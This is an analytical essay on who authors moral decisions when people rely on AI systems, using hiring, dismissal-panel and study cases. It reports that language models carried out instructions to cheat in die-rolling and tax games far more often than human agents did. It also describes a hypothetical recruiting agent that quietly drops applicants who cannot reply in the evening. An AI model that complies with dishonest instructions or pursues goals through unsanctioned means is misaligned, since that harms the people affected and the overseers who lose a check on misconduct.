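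From this she concludes that computers may make derivative decisions but not original ones. In her view, they cannot be moral agents because they cannot grasp what it is to feel pain or lose one's life. If a computer made an original decision that caused harm, nobody could rightly be resented for it. Her objection does not depend on computers making worse decisions than people.

In the hiring case, nobody at the firm decided that career gaps should count, so the software was not applying anyone's decision when it marked the carer down. By Alrawashdeh's standard, it did what only a moral agent should do. Yet it seemed only to apply the firm's idea of merit to each applicant, which everyone involved would have called clerical work.

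But she is too quick to excuse the nurse. The people who wrote the guidelines knew how often young women have heart attacks, but they couldn't know that this one was grey and sweating. If the guidelines let him move a patient up the queue, whether to do so was his own moral decision. Someone who applies a rule to a case can be the author of the judgement that the rule fits it, even if they had no say in the rule.

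### Does adopting a rule make someone the author of its results?

In *AI as Mediator*, Williamson (2021) argues that responsibility stays with whoever adopts a rule. He gives the example of deciding, after several soakings, to take an umbrella whenever the forecast gives more than a 30 per cent chance of rain. From then on he just checks his phone. If he leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet, he can't blame the phone, because he chose the rule and the risk that came with it. Williamson thinks decisions about other people work the same way, and that anyone who traces the chain back far enough will find a person who commissioned it. He adds that an explicit rule has an advantage over intuition because people can check how well it performs.

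The umbrella rule is close to an ideal case of authorship. Under the threshold formula, choosing 30 per cent implies that he considers a soaking about 2.3 times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. He may never have calculated this, but he has experienced both and would notice if the balance felt wrong. He can also state the whole rule in one line.

The manager's rule, "read the top fifty", is just as short, but most of its content is in how the applicants are ranked, which she can't inspect. She also gets much less feedback. An interviewer will notice if a weak applicant gets through, but if nobody reads a strong applicant's file, the firm never learns of the mistake. Williamson's point about checking performance therefore applies to only one of the two errors, unless the firm also reads some of the rejected files.

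So the claim is right about accountability but too broad about authorship. The manager put the rule into use, and the carer may fairly hold her to account for its effects. But she is the author only of the choices she made, such as how much staff time to use. She did not decide how much a career gap should count against someone, just as a person who signs a contract unread does not decide its individual terms. She did decide to adopt the rule, though, and if she knew that she was leaving important questions open, that was itself a moral choice she must defend.

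The difference grows when the instruction is only a goal. Suppose the firm replaces the ranking with an AI agent, software that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. A director tells it to fill five sales posts by the end of the month at the lowest cost. In the agent's data, applicants who answer a message within an hour are more likely to accept an offer, so the agent starts sending messages at nine in the evening and drops anyone who doesn't reply by ten, including parents who are putting their children to bed.

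The director chose speed and economy, but she did not choose to prefer people with free evenings and might be appalled to hear of it. On Williamson's account, she is responsible because she commissioned the work. But a goal leaves many more moral questions open than a rule does. If she had given the same goal to a human recruiter, the recruiter would have settled those questions and could have explained why. With the agent, nobody has settled them unless the director has to approve each new criterion before the agent uses it, or ruled out methods like this one in advance, which works only for the methods she thinks of.

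### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. He wanted to judge each official by what he or she had contributed, and by ordinary excuses such as ignorance and compulsion. He rejected both holding the person at the top responsible for everything and holding everyone responsible together. Technology makes the problem harder because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people and technical components share tasks and affect one another in ways that depend on the setting.

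*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares organisations with AI systems, since both can pursue goals and neither is an individual human being. According to List, people are responsible for what such an entity does only if they carried out the act, authorised it, or designed the organisation or system. In the hiring case, the recruiter carried out the rejection, the director who bought the software authorised it, and the vendor designed the software. Their shares of responsibility may not add up to what one person would bear for doing the same thing alone.

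List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level. Yet the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths.

Authorship raises a different problem from blame. Blame comes in amounts, and there are formulas for dividing it, so the slight carelessness of ten people may add up to a serious fault. Thought does not add up in this way. If ten people each assume that somebody else has considered career gaps, it may be that nobody has.

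People usually raise the problem of many hands after something has gone wrong and they want to know whom to blame. Babushkina argues that writers on AI have concentrated too much on assigning blame afterwards and should pay more attention to the person who is still deciding and can still ask whether the machine's output is a good reason to act. A firm can likewise ask who decided how much a career gap counts against an applicant before it rejects anybody.

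### A panel and its software

A group can produce a decision that most of its members oppose, even if each member is careful and honest. Suppose an employee, Victor, is accused of claiming pay for hours he did not work. A panel of three has to consider whether he did it and whether doing it would warrant dismissal. Each member enters an answer to both questions in the firm's case-management software.

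| Member | Did the misconduct occur? | Would it warrant dismissal? | Member's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | Yes | Yes | Dismiss |
| Martin | Yes | No | Keep |
| Joan | No | Yes | Keep |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Keep |

The software combines the majority answer to each question. Two of the three members say the misconduct occurred, and a different two say it would warrant dismissal. The software therefore produces a letter dismissing Victor, although only Leila thinks he should be dismissed.

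Suppose the members also vote on whether the investigation was fair, and each answers no to a different one of the three questions. Every question still gets a two-to-one majority for yes, so the software still dismisses Victor, even though all three members would now keep him.

The software has not malfunctioned. If the panel voted only on the outcome, Victor would keep his job, but the firm would then hold that he did it, that it warrants dismissal, and that he should stay. It would also have trouble treating the next case consistently. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, among others, have studied this problem mathematically. As List summarises the results, a group cannot always adopt the majority's answer to every question and keep its judgements consistent. In extreme cases the group can hold a view that none of its members shares.

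Whoever configured the software therefore made a moral choice between a decision with coherent reasons and a decision that most of the panel supports. The members may not know that anyone made this choice, and Martin and Joan could each leave believing that Victor was safe.

Joan's position is especially uncomfortable. She thinks Victor did nothing wrong, so whether the alleged wrongdoing would warrant dismissal is a hypothetical question for her, and she might answer it without much thought. But if she had said no, he would have kept his job. Once she understands how the software combines the votes, she has a reason to answer dishonestly to save him.

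Leila and Joan settled the value question in Victor's case, because both believe that false claims for pay warrant dismissal. Leila and Martin settled the facts. Only Leila helped settle both, so only she could sincerely tell Victor that he deserved to be dismissed. Martin and Joan could defend the dismissal only by defending the procedure, which they can't do if nobody told them what it was.

### Can the firm be the author?

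Perhaps the author is the company itself. According to List, an organisation can be an agent in its own right if it has something that works as beliefs about the world, something that works as goals, and the ability to act on them. A company qualifies because nobody can explain its behaviour well without treating it as pursuing goals. People who happen to be walking down the same street don't qualify as an agent, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

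Being an agent is not enough to be responsible, since animals are agents too. List adds three conditions. The organisation must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, have access to the information those judgements need, and control what it does. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through bodies such as an ethics committee. Pettit calls such an organisation "conversable", because outsiders can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back.

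A firm can therefore be the author of a decision that most of the people involved opposed. Suppose the firm's directors discussed how panels should combine their votes, and chose question-by-question voting so that employees would always get coherent reasons. Suppose also that the panel sees the result before the letter goes out and can send the case back. Two members of the panel would have kept Victor, but the values behind his dismissal still have an author, because if he asks why, somebody can explain the findings, the standard and the procedure, and say that the firm stands by all three.

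If instead the combining rule came with the software, and the letter went out automatically, the firm dismissed Victor without judging that it should. It is still accountable, and it should pay if the dismissal was wrong. But it did not use the capacity to make moral judgements that List relies on.

One objection is that a firm is conversable only because some of its people are. List replies that it does not matter how an organisation manages to respond to reasons, as long as it does. He accepts that, if only the function matters, software could in principle be a moral agent too, though he doesn't claim that any existing system is one. He suggests that organisations are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Alrawashdeh, by contrast, denies moral agency to anything that can't feel pain. By that test a firm is not a moral agent either, because it does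 not suffer, whatever its staff may feel. Anyone who wants to accept firms as authors but rule out software needs some other difference between them.

An ethics committee differs from the panel's software, at least for now. The committee's members know what it is to lose a job, and any of them can object when a procedure produces an absurd result. The committee's judgement may differ from each member's, but it draws on theirs. Nothing in the software corresponds to Joan saying, "That isn't what I meant." This is a weaker claim than Alrawashdeh's, since it depends on how firms and software work at present, but it is enough for the case of the dismissal. Victor's firm can be the author of its decision only if the procedure allows someone to make such an objection.

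### Agency laundering

So far everyone has acted in good faith, but a manager who knows what she wants can also use a machine to hide it. In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham call this *agency laundering*. People do it when they obscure their moral responsibility by getting a technology or process to act, so that others cannot demand an account from them.

People can hide their role in a decision behind other people as well as behind machines. Suppose the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears angering its teachers. She appoints a committee that she knows will vote to abolish it, then tells the teachers that the committee decided. She is responsible for the curriculum, but by giving the committee a causal role and presenting it as neutral, she conceals her own role and avoids having to explain herself. If she had appointed the same committee because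 she believed in shared decisions, it would have been honest delegation, even if she could have predicted the vote.

Rubel and colleagues find laundering in school districts that use software to evaluate teachers. The Houston district used a proprietary system to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and dismissed some who scored low. It defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that is different from measuring how much a teacher contributed to it. Teachers could not check their scores. The district also refused to correct individual errors, saying it would have to pay to reanalyze the whole district, which might change other teachers' results.

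They judge Uber's messages to its drivers differently. Uber has openly described its reminders that a driver is close to her earnings goal as nudges. But its predictions that fares are about to surge bring more drivers to an area, which makes the surge less likely, and the company has then said that the market sets the price. Uber designed the pricing and sent the messages, so blaming the market leaves out Uber's role.

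The head of department is laundering her agency, because she is the author of her decision and hides it. In the carer's case, the hiring firm has no such decision to hide, because nobody there decided how much a career gap should count against an applicant. An applicant may not be able to tell the two cases apart, since in both she hears that "the system" ranked her low. But if the firm's director learns that the software penalises carers, decides that this suits her, and keeps telling applicants that the ranking is objective, she has become the author and is laundering her agency. The firm would also be laundering its agency if it told applicants that machine learning is too complex for anyone to answer for, when it could have tested the product before buying it.

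### The moral crumple zone

In agency laundering, the blame goes to the machine. It can also go to the person nearest the machine, as Susienka feared for people who review a machine's decisions. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Here the person takes the blame, which protects the system.

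Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as planned. But a relief valve stuck open, so water drained out of the reactor. Nothing in the control room directly showed the water level, and an indirect reading led the operators to believe there was too much. They therefore turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

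Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was mainly due to human error. The presidential commission also stressed human failures, although it described problems throughout the organisation. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was giving trouble and had kept the reactor running. Workers had tested valves in a way that saved time and money, and left some of them closed. Elish objects that public attention focused on the last people to touch the controls and largely ignored those who designed the control room or ran the plant, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

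The recruiter could easily end up in the same position. If a newspaper reports that the firm rejects carers, the override button makes her an obvious person to blame, even though the carer's file never reached her. The firm could also avoid blame by telling applicants that the system decided and telling the recruiter that she should have overridden it. Her share of the blame depends on what she could have done. She bears none for the carer's file, but she does bear some for the fifty files she opened and perhaps approved without reading.

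### Distributed morality

Some harms have no author because no single step leading to them is wrong. Floridi uses the term *distributed morality* for large moral effects that arise from many local interactions between agents, not all of them human. He thinks people will misunderstand such effects if they look only for individuals who meant to cause them.

Hiring could produce an effect of this kind if many firms bought the same ranking. Suppose the carer applies for ten similar jobs and has a 30 per cent chance of an interview for each. If the firms judge her independently, her chance of getting at least one interview is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If they all use the same ranking and the same cut-off, either all ten will interview her or none will, so her chance is 30 per cent. The damage comes from the firms all making the same decision, since each is as likely to interview her as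 it would have been on its own.

Calling responsibility distributed risks giving everyone a little of it and nobody enough to act on. Each of the ten firms can truthfully say that it did not shut the carer out of her profession. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, answers this objection by proposing to hold every agent that helped cause the harm fully responsible by default, whatever it intended. Strict liability in law is similar, in that it makes a company pay for a defective product even if it took every care. An agent could escape responsibility by showing why it should not be held responsible.

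Making each firm answer for the whole effect is a promising way to get people to prevent harm, because each firm would have a reason to ask who else used the ranking. It works less well for software, which cannot pay or apologise. It may also be hard on the recruiter, who helped to cause the harm and might have to prove her innocence with less legal help than the vendor has.

Floridi's proposal also doesn't identify an author, because it deliberately sets aside what people intended, whereas authorship depends on what they judged. The ten firms could all accept full responsibility, compensate the carer and change their software without any of them having considered how much four years of nursing a parent should count. Williamson's advice to look for the person who commissioned the system is more useful here, as long as we expect to find more than one. Each firm had a director who signed the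 contract and could have asked the vendor how many of the firm's competitors had already signed one.

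## How do people act and feel when a machine shares the choice?

Suppose the recruiter does read the carer's file. She means to advance the carer, but turns her down after seeing that the software ranked her 212th. The recruiter later tells a colleague that the decision was entirely her own. The carer, who has heard about the software, blames the vendor.

Researchers can measure how far the machine changed the choice, how far the person feels that the choice was hers, and how far other people hold her responsible. They can find the first by comparing what people decide with and without the machine, but they have to ask the person about the second. We can learn little about one of these from a result about another. None of them is a direct measure of moral authorship, because a person may change her mind for good reasons, or feel responsible for a decision whose values she never considered.

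Early experiments suggested that people would want to keep machines out of moral decisions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) describes a 2018 finding by Bigman and Gray that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the results were good. Newer experiments often put participants in the position of the person deciding, and those experiments have produced quite different results.

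### How far a machine changes the answer

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers because everybody else in the room did. The researchers, who work at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. Another group answered on a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers. A third group heard the answers of what they took to be an AI system, and a fourth also heard it give a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which an assistant played on cue. In 12 of the dilemmas, the other people or the machine gave an answer that most people would reject.

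Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and much more than the AI without reasons. On their index, where a lower number means more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. The two AI groups differed by 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's d, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large). The human group and the AI with reasons differed by 0.22, which was not statistically significant. With only about forty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this doesn't show that the two had equal influence.

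The index is a bigger problem. Venerina and colleagues say that it measures how far people's answers were from "predicted" answers taken from the control group, and that a smaller distance means more conformity. But the control group answered without pressure, so a smaller distance ought to mean less conformity. They also compare the three influenced groups only with one another. It is therefore hard to say how many answers the machine changed, or whether the AI without reasons changed any.

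Participants said each answer aloud and also wrote one on a private form. In the human group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent when an AI gave reasons and 0.8 per cent when it gave none. Many people in the human group evidently said things they didn't believe. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people who heard the machine's reasons really changed their minds, which is plausible because nobody has to save face in front of a recording. However, the researchers did not check whether the new opinions lasted.

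If they are right, a recruiter who gives in to her colleagues still has her own judgement to return to, but one who accepts a machine's reasoning may not. One participant had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved was in the same position, so saving five people might be right. He may have weighed that point for himself. Another participant agreed that the AI knew more about morality than he did, which sounds more like deference.

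Findings conflict on whether a machine's reasons are what influence people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice influenced people even when it came without reasons. The findings may differ because people already trusted ChatGPT but not an unknown robotic voice. Several people who heard the voice without reasons assumed that its developers had not finished training it. A firm therefore can't assume that its staff will ignore a score that comes without reasons.

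### The feeling of having decided

Venerina and colleagues also interviewed 60 participants and asked whether the disputed answers had felt entirely like their own decisions. One man who had heard the AI's reasons said this had made the position clearer and given him something of a hint. He added, "I felt that the authorship was mine." Another participant used the AI to confirm that she was going in the right direction and thought choosing without it would have been harder. People in the human group more often spoke of pressure and fear of judgement, although one enjoyed following the group and still called the decision her own.

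The researchers present these interviews only as illustrations and give no counts. The interviews show that a person can describe a machine as a guide and still claim full authorship, but not how often this happens.

Both of the man's statements may be true, but the arguments used in the experiment give reason for doubt. One recorded message appealed to minimising harm, and another to the principle that whether an act is permissible depends on intention, not outcome. These principles often conflict. A participant who agreed with each one whenever the machine used it would be following the machine, even if every argument felt convincing at the time. Checking participants' answers across the 12 dilemmas could show whether anyone did this, but Venerina and colleagues don't report doing so.

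A 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues found that people followed ChatGPT's moral advice while underestimating its influence on them. People may therefore be least able to report the machine's influence when it is strongest.

How responsible people feel also depends on how much choice the machine leaves them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people recruited online supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how morally responsible they, the system and its developer were.

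People with only one available action felt much less responsible than everyone else. The number of options had a large effect, accounting for roughly 36 per cent of the variation in people's ranked answers (calculated from the published test statistic). But people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Both groups felt more strongly than people with one option that they had contributed to the crash and understood the situation. People could reject every action, but did so in under 2 per cent of decisions.

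Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice remains. But they also warn that if a system leaves one sensible option and one absurd one, the person may feel responsible for a choice she didn't really have. If the recruiter's screen showed two candidates and hid the other 398, she might feel that she had chosen, though the software had made most of the choice.

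The experiment is limited evidence about hiring. Its participants were not experts, nobody could get hurt, and a seven-second decision about bad weather involves little weighing of values. The researchers also asked about responsibility rather than ownership, and the two can differ. A driver whose brakes fail may feel responsible for an accident without feeling that she chose it.

### Taking more of the responsibility

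*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants imagined a two-member team at a bank that processes loan applications. The second member was either a colleague or an AI system. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but participants were not told which member had caused it. They then divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

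| What participants judged | Human's share, with an AI | Human's share, with a colleague | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves, after discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| An employee, after a filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Themselves, after irresponsible lending | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Themselves, after discrimination (repeated) | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| An employee called Jo, after discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

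In every comparison, the human received a larger share when the other member was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that this is because people see an AI as working within limits set by others, and the human as free to do something else. In the experiment that measured this perceived autonomy, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. People's beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain any of the effect.

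The experiments were not preregistered. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, using a similar slider, so they may have made the second answer fit the first. The averages also hide disagreement. In the first experiment, answers varied much more when the other member was an AI, perhaps because most people split the blame fairly evenly with a colleague but hold strong and opposite views about machines.

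The slider causes a further difficulty because it measures shares. Suppose a recruiter thinks she deserves 6 points of blame out of 10, whoever she works with. If she also gives a colleague 6, her share is 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent. If she gives the software only 3, her share is 6 out of 9, or 67 per cent. Her share rises by 17 percentage points, although she feels no more responsible. The experiments therefore show that people assign less responsibility to an AI than to a colleague, but not that working with an AI makes them feel more responsible in absolute terms.

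A slider with two ends also leaves out the bank's managers and the vendor. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants, found that when people could blame each party separately, they placed a good deal of blame on both the developers and the users of AI systems that caused harm. Giving a simple explanation of the system's decision made no difference. If the explanation was openly discriminatory, people blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the machine more. How much they blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame machines at all.

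*Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, comes closer to the hiring case. It describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about candidates to make recruitment more effective. Managers took more responsibility for a possible breach of ethics when an algorithm recommended using the information than when the human-resources department did. When the scenario involved no breach, the source of the recommendation made no difference. The university suggests that managers could assume their human colleagues had good reasons, but could not share moral responsibility with an algorithm. The university's account gives no effect sizes, and managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy to fill and their own manager is waiting.

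### Handing the choice over

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Hüholt and Szech had people choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on the group. They learned nothing about how either would decide.

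In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17 per cent delegated the decision when they could give it to an AI, compared with 6.75 per cent when they could give it to a person. In larger German and American samples, totalling more than 4,800 people, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. People delegated more when they found the decision difficult. In the larger experiment, 41 per cent of those who found it very difficult delegated, compared with 17 per cent of those who found it very easy. If recruiters behave the same way, they will most often hand over the moral cases they find hardest, which are also the cases where their own judgement matters most.

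People who delegated also felt less responsible, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference was about a quarter of a point larger when they delegated to an AI. Delegating may not have caused this difference, because people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

Hüholt and Szech found some evidence that people adjust their beliefs to make delegation easier to justify. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated it at 2.47 in both cases. Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, the difference probably reflects the situation rather than their earlier opinions, but it is small, at 0.17 standard deviations.

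In a 2025 preprint, *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman studied a case in which people could benefit from handing over responsibility. In their version of the dictator game, one participant divided $10 between himself and a stranger, and could involve ChatGPT by spending considerably more time on the experiment. ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35 per cent of participants did so, and they gave the stranger significantly less money. A control group could use an ordinary computer program instead, which helped to rule out the possibility that any program would have the same effect.

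Tontrup and Sprigman found that people with a generous disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT. They argue that such people feel worse about keeping the money, and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. This explanation is reasonable, but some participants may have decided to keep more first and then involved ChatGPT to feel better about it. In either case, the participant chose the split and remained its author, though involving ChatGPT perhaps weakened his sense of authorship.

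### Why the findings conflict

Working with a machine seems to make people take more responsibility in some experiments and less in others. Differences in what the participants were free to do and what the researchers asked them explain most of this conflict.

| Research | The person's position | What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Belongs to an imagined team that has made a mistake | Human's share, compared with the partner's | Larger with an AI than with a colleague |
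| Poznań University of Economics and Business | Decides whether to follow a recommendation | Own responsibility for a possible breach | Greater when an algorithm gives the recommendation |
| Faas and colleagues | Supervises a drone with more or fewer options | Own responsibility after a crash | Lower only with a single option |
| Hüholt and Szech | Keeps a donation decision or hands it over | Own responsibility for the decision | Lower after handing it over, especially to an AI |

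Hüholt and Szech's figures suggest that the most important difference is whether the person keeps the decision. Among people who chose the donation themselves, those who could have delegated to an AI felt slightly more responsible, by 0.16 points, than those who could have delegated to a person. The drop in felt responsibility among people who did delegate was 0.24 points larger for AI, which left those who had chosen the AI about 0.08 points below those who had chosen a person. People who go on deciding may therefore feel that they share the responsibility less with a machine than with a colleague, although a machine may relieve those who want to stop deciding of slightly more of it.

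The drone experiment fits this explanation. People with one option had lost their choice without asking to, and they felt less responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues expect that their effect might reverse if an organisation gave the AI broad authority or described its employees as bound by procedure. The recruiter is somewhere in between if her manager punishes overrides, though observers may see her override button and not the manager.

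People who gladly accept responsibility in a questionnaire may be less willing to accept it at work, where the consequences are real. Nyilasy's participants had nothing to lose by accepting blame for an imaginary loan. In the donation experiment, delegation to an AI rose from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent when the decision was real, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent.

Responsibility judgments also depend on whether people are judging themselves or someone else. Hüholt and Szech cite research by Dong and Bocian, who found in 2024 that people held AI more responsible for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. Nyilasy's participants were likewise easier on themselves than on Jo, by about eight points when the partner was an AI and about ten when the partner was a colleague, so this leniency was not limited to decisions shared with machines.

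A better experiment would vary these factors separately. It would assign some people to keep the decision and others to give it up, pair each with a machine or a person, attach real consequences, and ask about each party's responsibility on a separate scale. It should also include people who decide alone. Without them, researchers can show that people feel more responsible when they share a decision with a machine than with a colleague, but not whether either arrangement makes them feel less responsible than deciding alone.

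### Cheating through a machine

When people give a machine instructions instead of receiving its advice, the effect on their behaviour can be very large. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine do it. The first two of the four main studies had 597 and 801 participants, and their results were very similar.

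| How the person was involved | Roughly how many were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for every possible roll | 75% |
| Chose example data for training the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to how explicit people had to be about lying. Someone who writes the rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, she only has to ask for profit and never has to specify a false report. This explanation works well for the last two groups, but less well for the rule-writers. They had to spell out the lie in full, yet many more of them cheated than people who reported the numbers themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Letting a machine make the final report may by itself make dishonesty easier.

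People did not seem to seek out the vaguer methods either. When the second study let them choose whether to delegate, about half did, whichever method was offered. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents, and no identifiable person lost anything.

Like the people who turned the dial to profit, the director who gave an AI agent only a hiring goal left the questionable part unspoken. She did not foresee what the agent would do, but some of them may have foreseen that the machine would lie and wanted it to. If so, they authored the dishonesty and avoided putting it into words. An observer who saw only the two instructions could not tell the cases apart.

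When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked other people to. In a second game, they had to declare earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. They told human agents to declare 85 per cent of the earnings on average and machines to declare 83 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die game. Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Whatever the exact figures, a manager who delegates to a machine that refuses less often loses a check on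 her own decisions. A human assistant may refuse a bad instruction, and the manager then has to reconsider it.

Managing people and machines together might also change how managers think about morality. *Beyond Efficiency*, by Guohua He and colleagues in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises four studies in the United States and China, including experiments and a multi-wave field survey. The researchers report that leaders who managed both human staff and AI became more inclined to moral relativism, here meaning the view that moral rules depend on context, and that this increased unethical behaviour. They think such leaders have to switch between human standards, such as fairness and empathy, and machine standards, such as efficiency and accuracy. The effect was weaker in leaders who liked clear, definite answers.

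The summary gives no effect sizes, and the field survey alone can't establish the cause, since firms that adopt AI may also put more pressure on their managers. Relativism also differs from a loss of authorship. A manager who decides that career gaps should count for pilots but not for sales staff may have good reasons to think the rule depends on context. She stops being the author only if she lets each system set the standard for its own part of the work and never asks how the standards fit together.

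### What people's own reports can show

The recruiter may overestimate or underestimate how much a decision was hers. Someone who has absorbed a machine's reasoning may feel like the sole author of an answer he would never have reached or tested alone. Someone who used ChatGPT to keep more of the $10 may feel like less of an author than he was. Feelings of responsibility are therefore not a reliable sign of who settled the values, and a firm can't correct for the error by assuming that staff exaggerate their role.

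People's other feelings do not seem to reveal the machine's influence either. The groups in Venerina and colleagues' study reported similar mental effort and similar mood changes, although they conformed to different degrees. Köbis and colleagues asked about many moral emotions and found no clear pattern, even though honesty fell from 95 to 15 per cent. People who accept responsibility do not necessarily act on it, either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which respondents generally accepted responsibility for operating a self-driving car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

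The reasons people give should be treated with similar caution. In the first donation experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to another person, the figures were 4 and 44 per cent. The two groups may have had different motives. But in the second experiment, people thought more highly of AI's moral ability when they had a real decision to hand over to it, so some of those who praised its judgement may have been looking for an acceptable excuse, even if they believed what they said.

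Self-report is still useful for the part of authorship that concerns answering for a decision. If the recruiter says, "I turned her down, and I will explain why," she commits herself to giving reasons, and others can ask for them, check whether she applies them to the next file, and hold her to them. Reports of discomfort are useful too. A recruiter who says she felt unable to disagree with the ranking may be describing a real penalty for overrides, and the firm can check whether there is one.

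She can't reliably report what she would have decided without the ranking. By the time anybody asks, she has seen it, and she may sincerely remember having doubted the carer all along. To find out, the firm would have to record her judgement before showing her the machine's ranking.

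## How can a person's contribution be measured from case records and tests?

Most firms that use hiring software keep a record of what the software proposed, what the recruiter decided and how long she took. Suppose the software gives only "advance" or "reject" for each applicant, and two recruiters, Irene and Paul, have each decided 100 applications. Each overrode the software six times and spent about four minutes per application. The firm can't use these records to tell the two recruiters apart, even though Irene may have judged every applicant and Paul hardly any.

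### Overrides and minutes

The *override rate* is the share of decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation, so it is 6 per cent for both recruiters. A rate may be low because the recruiter considered each case and agreed with the machine, or because she is rubber-stamping.

The firm can learn more if it knows how often the software is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on generative models that build and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine that is known to make mistakes isn't reviewing it, even if the process document calls for a review. This is a good test over many cases but proves little over a few. A recruiter with no overrides in 50 decisions could still have a true override rate of nearly 6 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval).

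Paul's override rate can also match the software's error rate without his overrides correcting any errors. If the software is wrong about six applicants in 100 and he overrides it on six others, he turns six wrong decisions into twelve. In hiring, "wrong" usually means that the software mispredicted who would be a "high performer", so a recruiter who thinks the firm is looking for the wrong qualities has reason to override accurate predictions too.

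A high override rate can come from prejudice or from general dislike of the software. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends also reviewing individual cases. Where the software drafts a letter or an assessment, the firm should count edits as well as overrides, because a recruiter can approve a draft after rewriting most of it.

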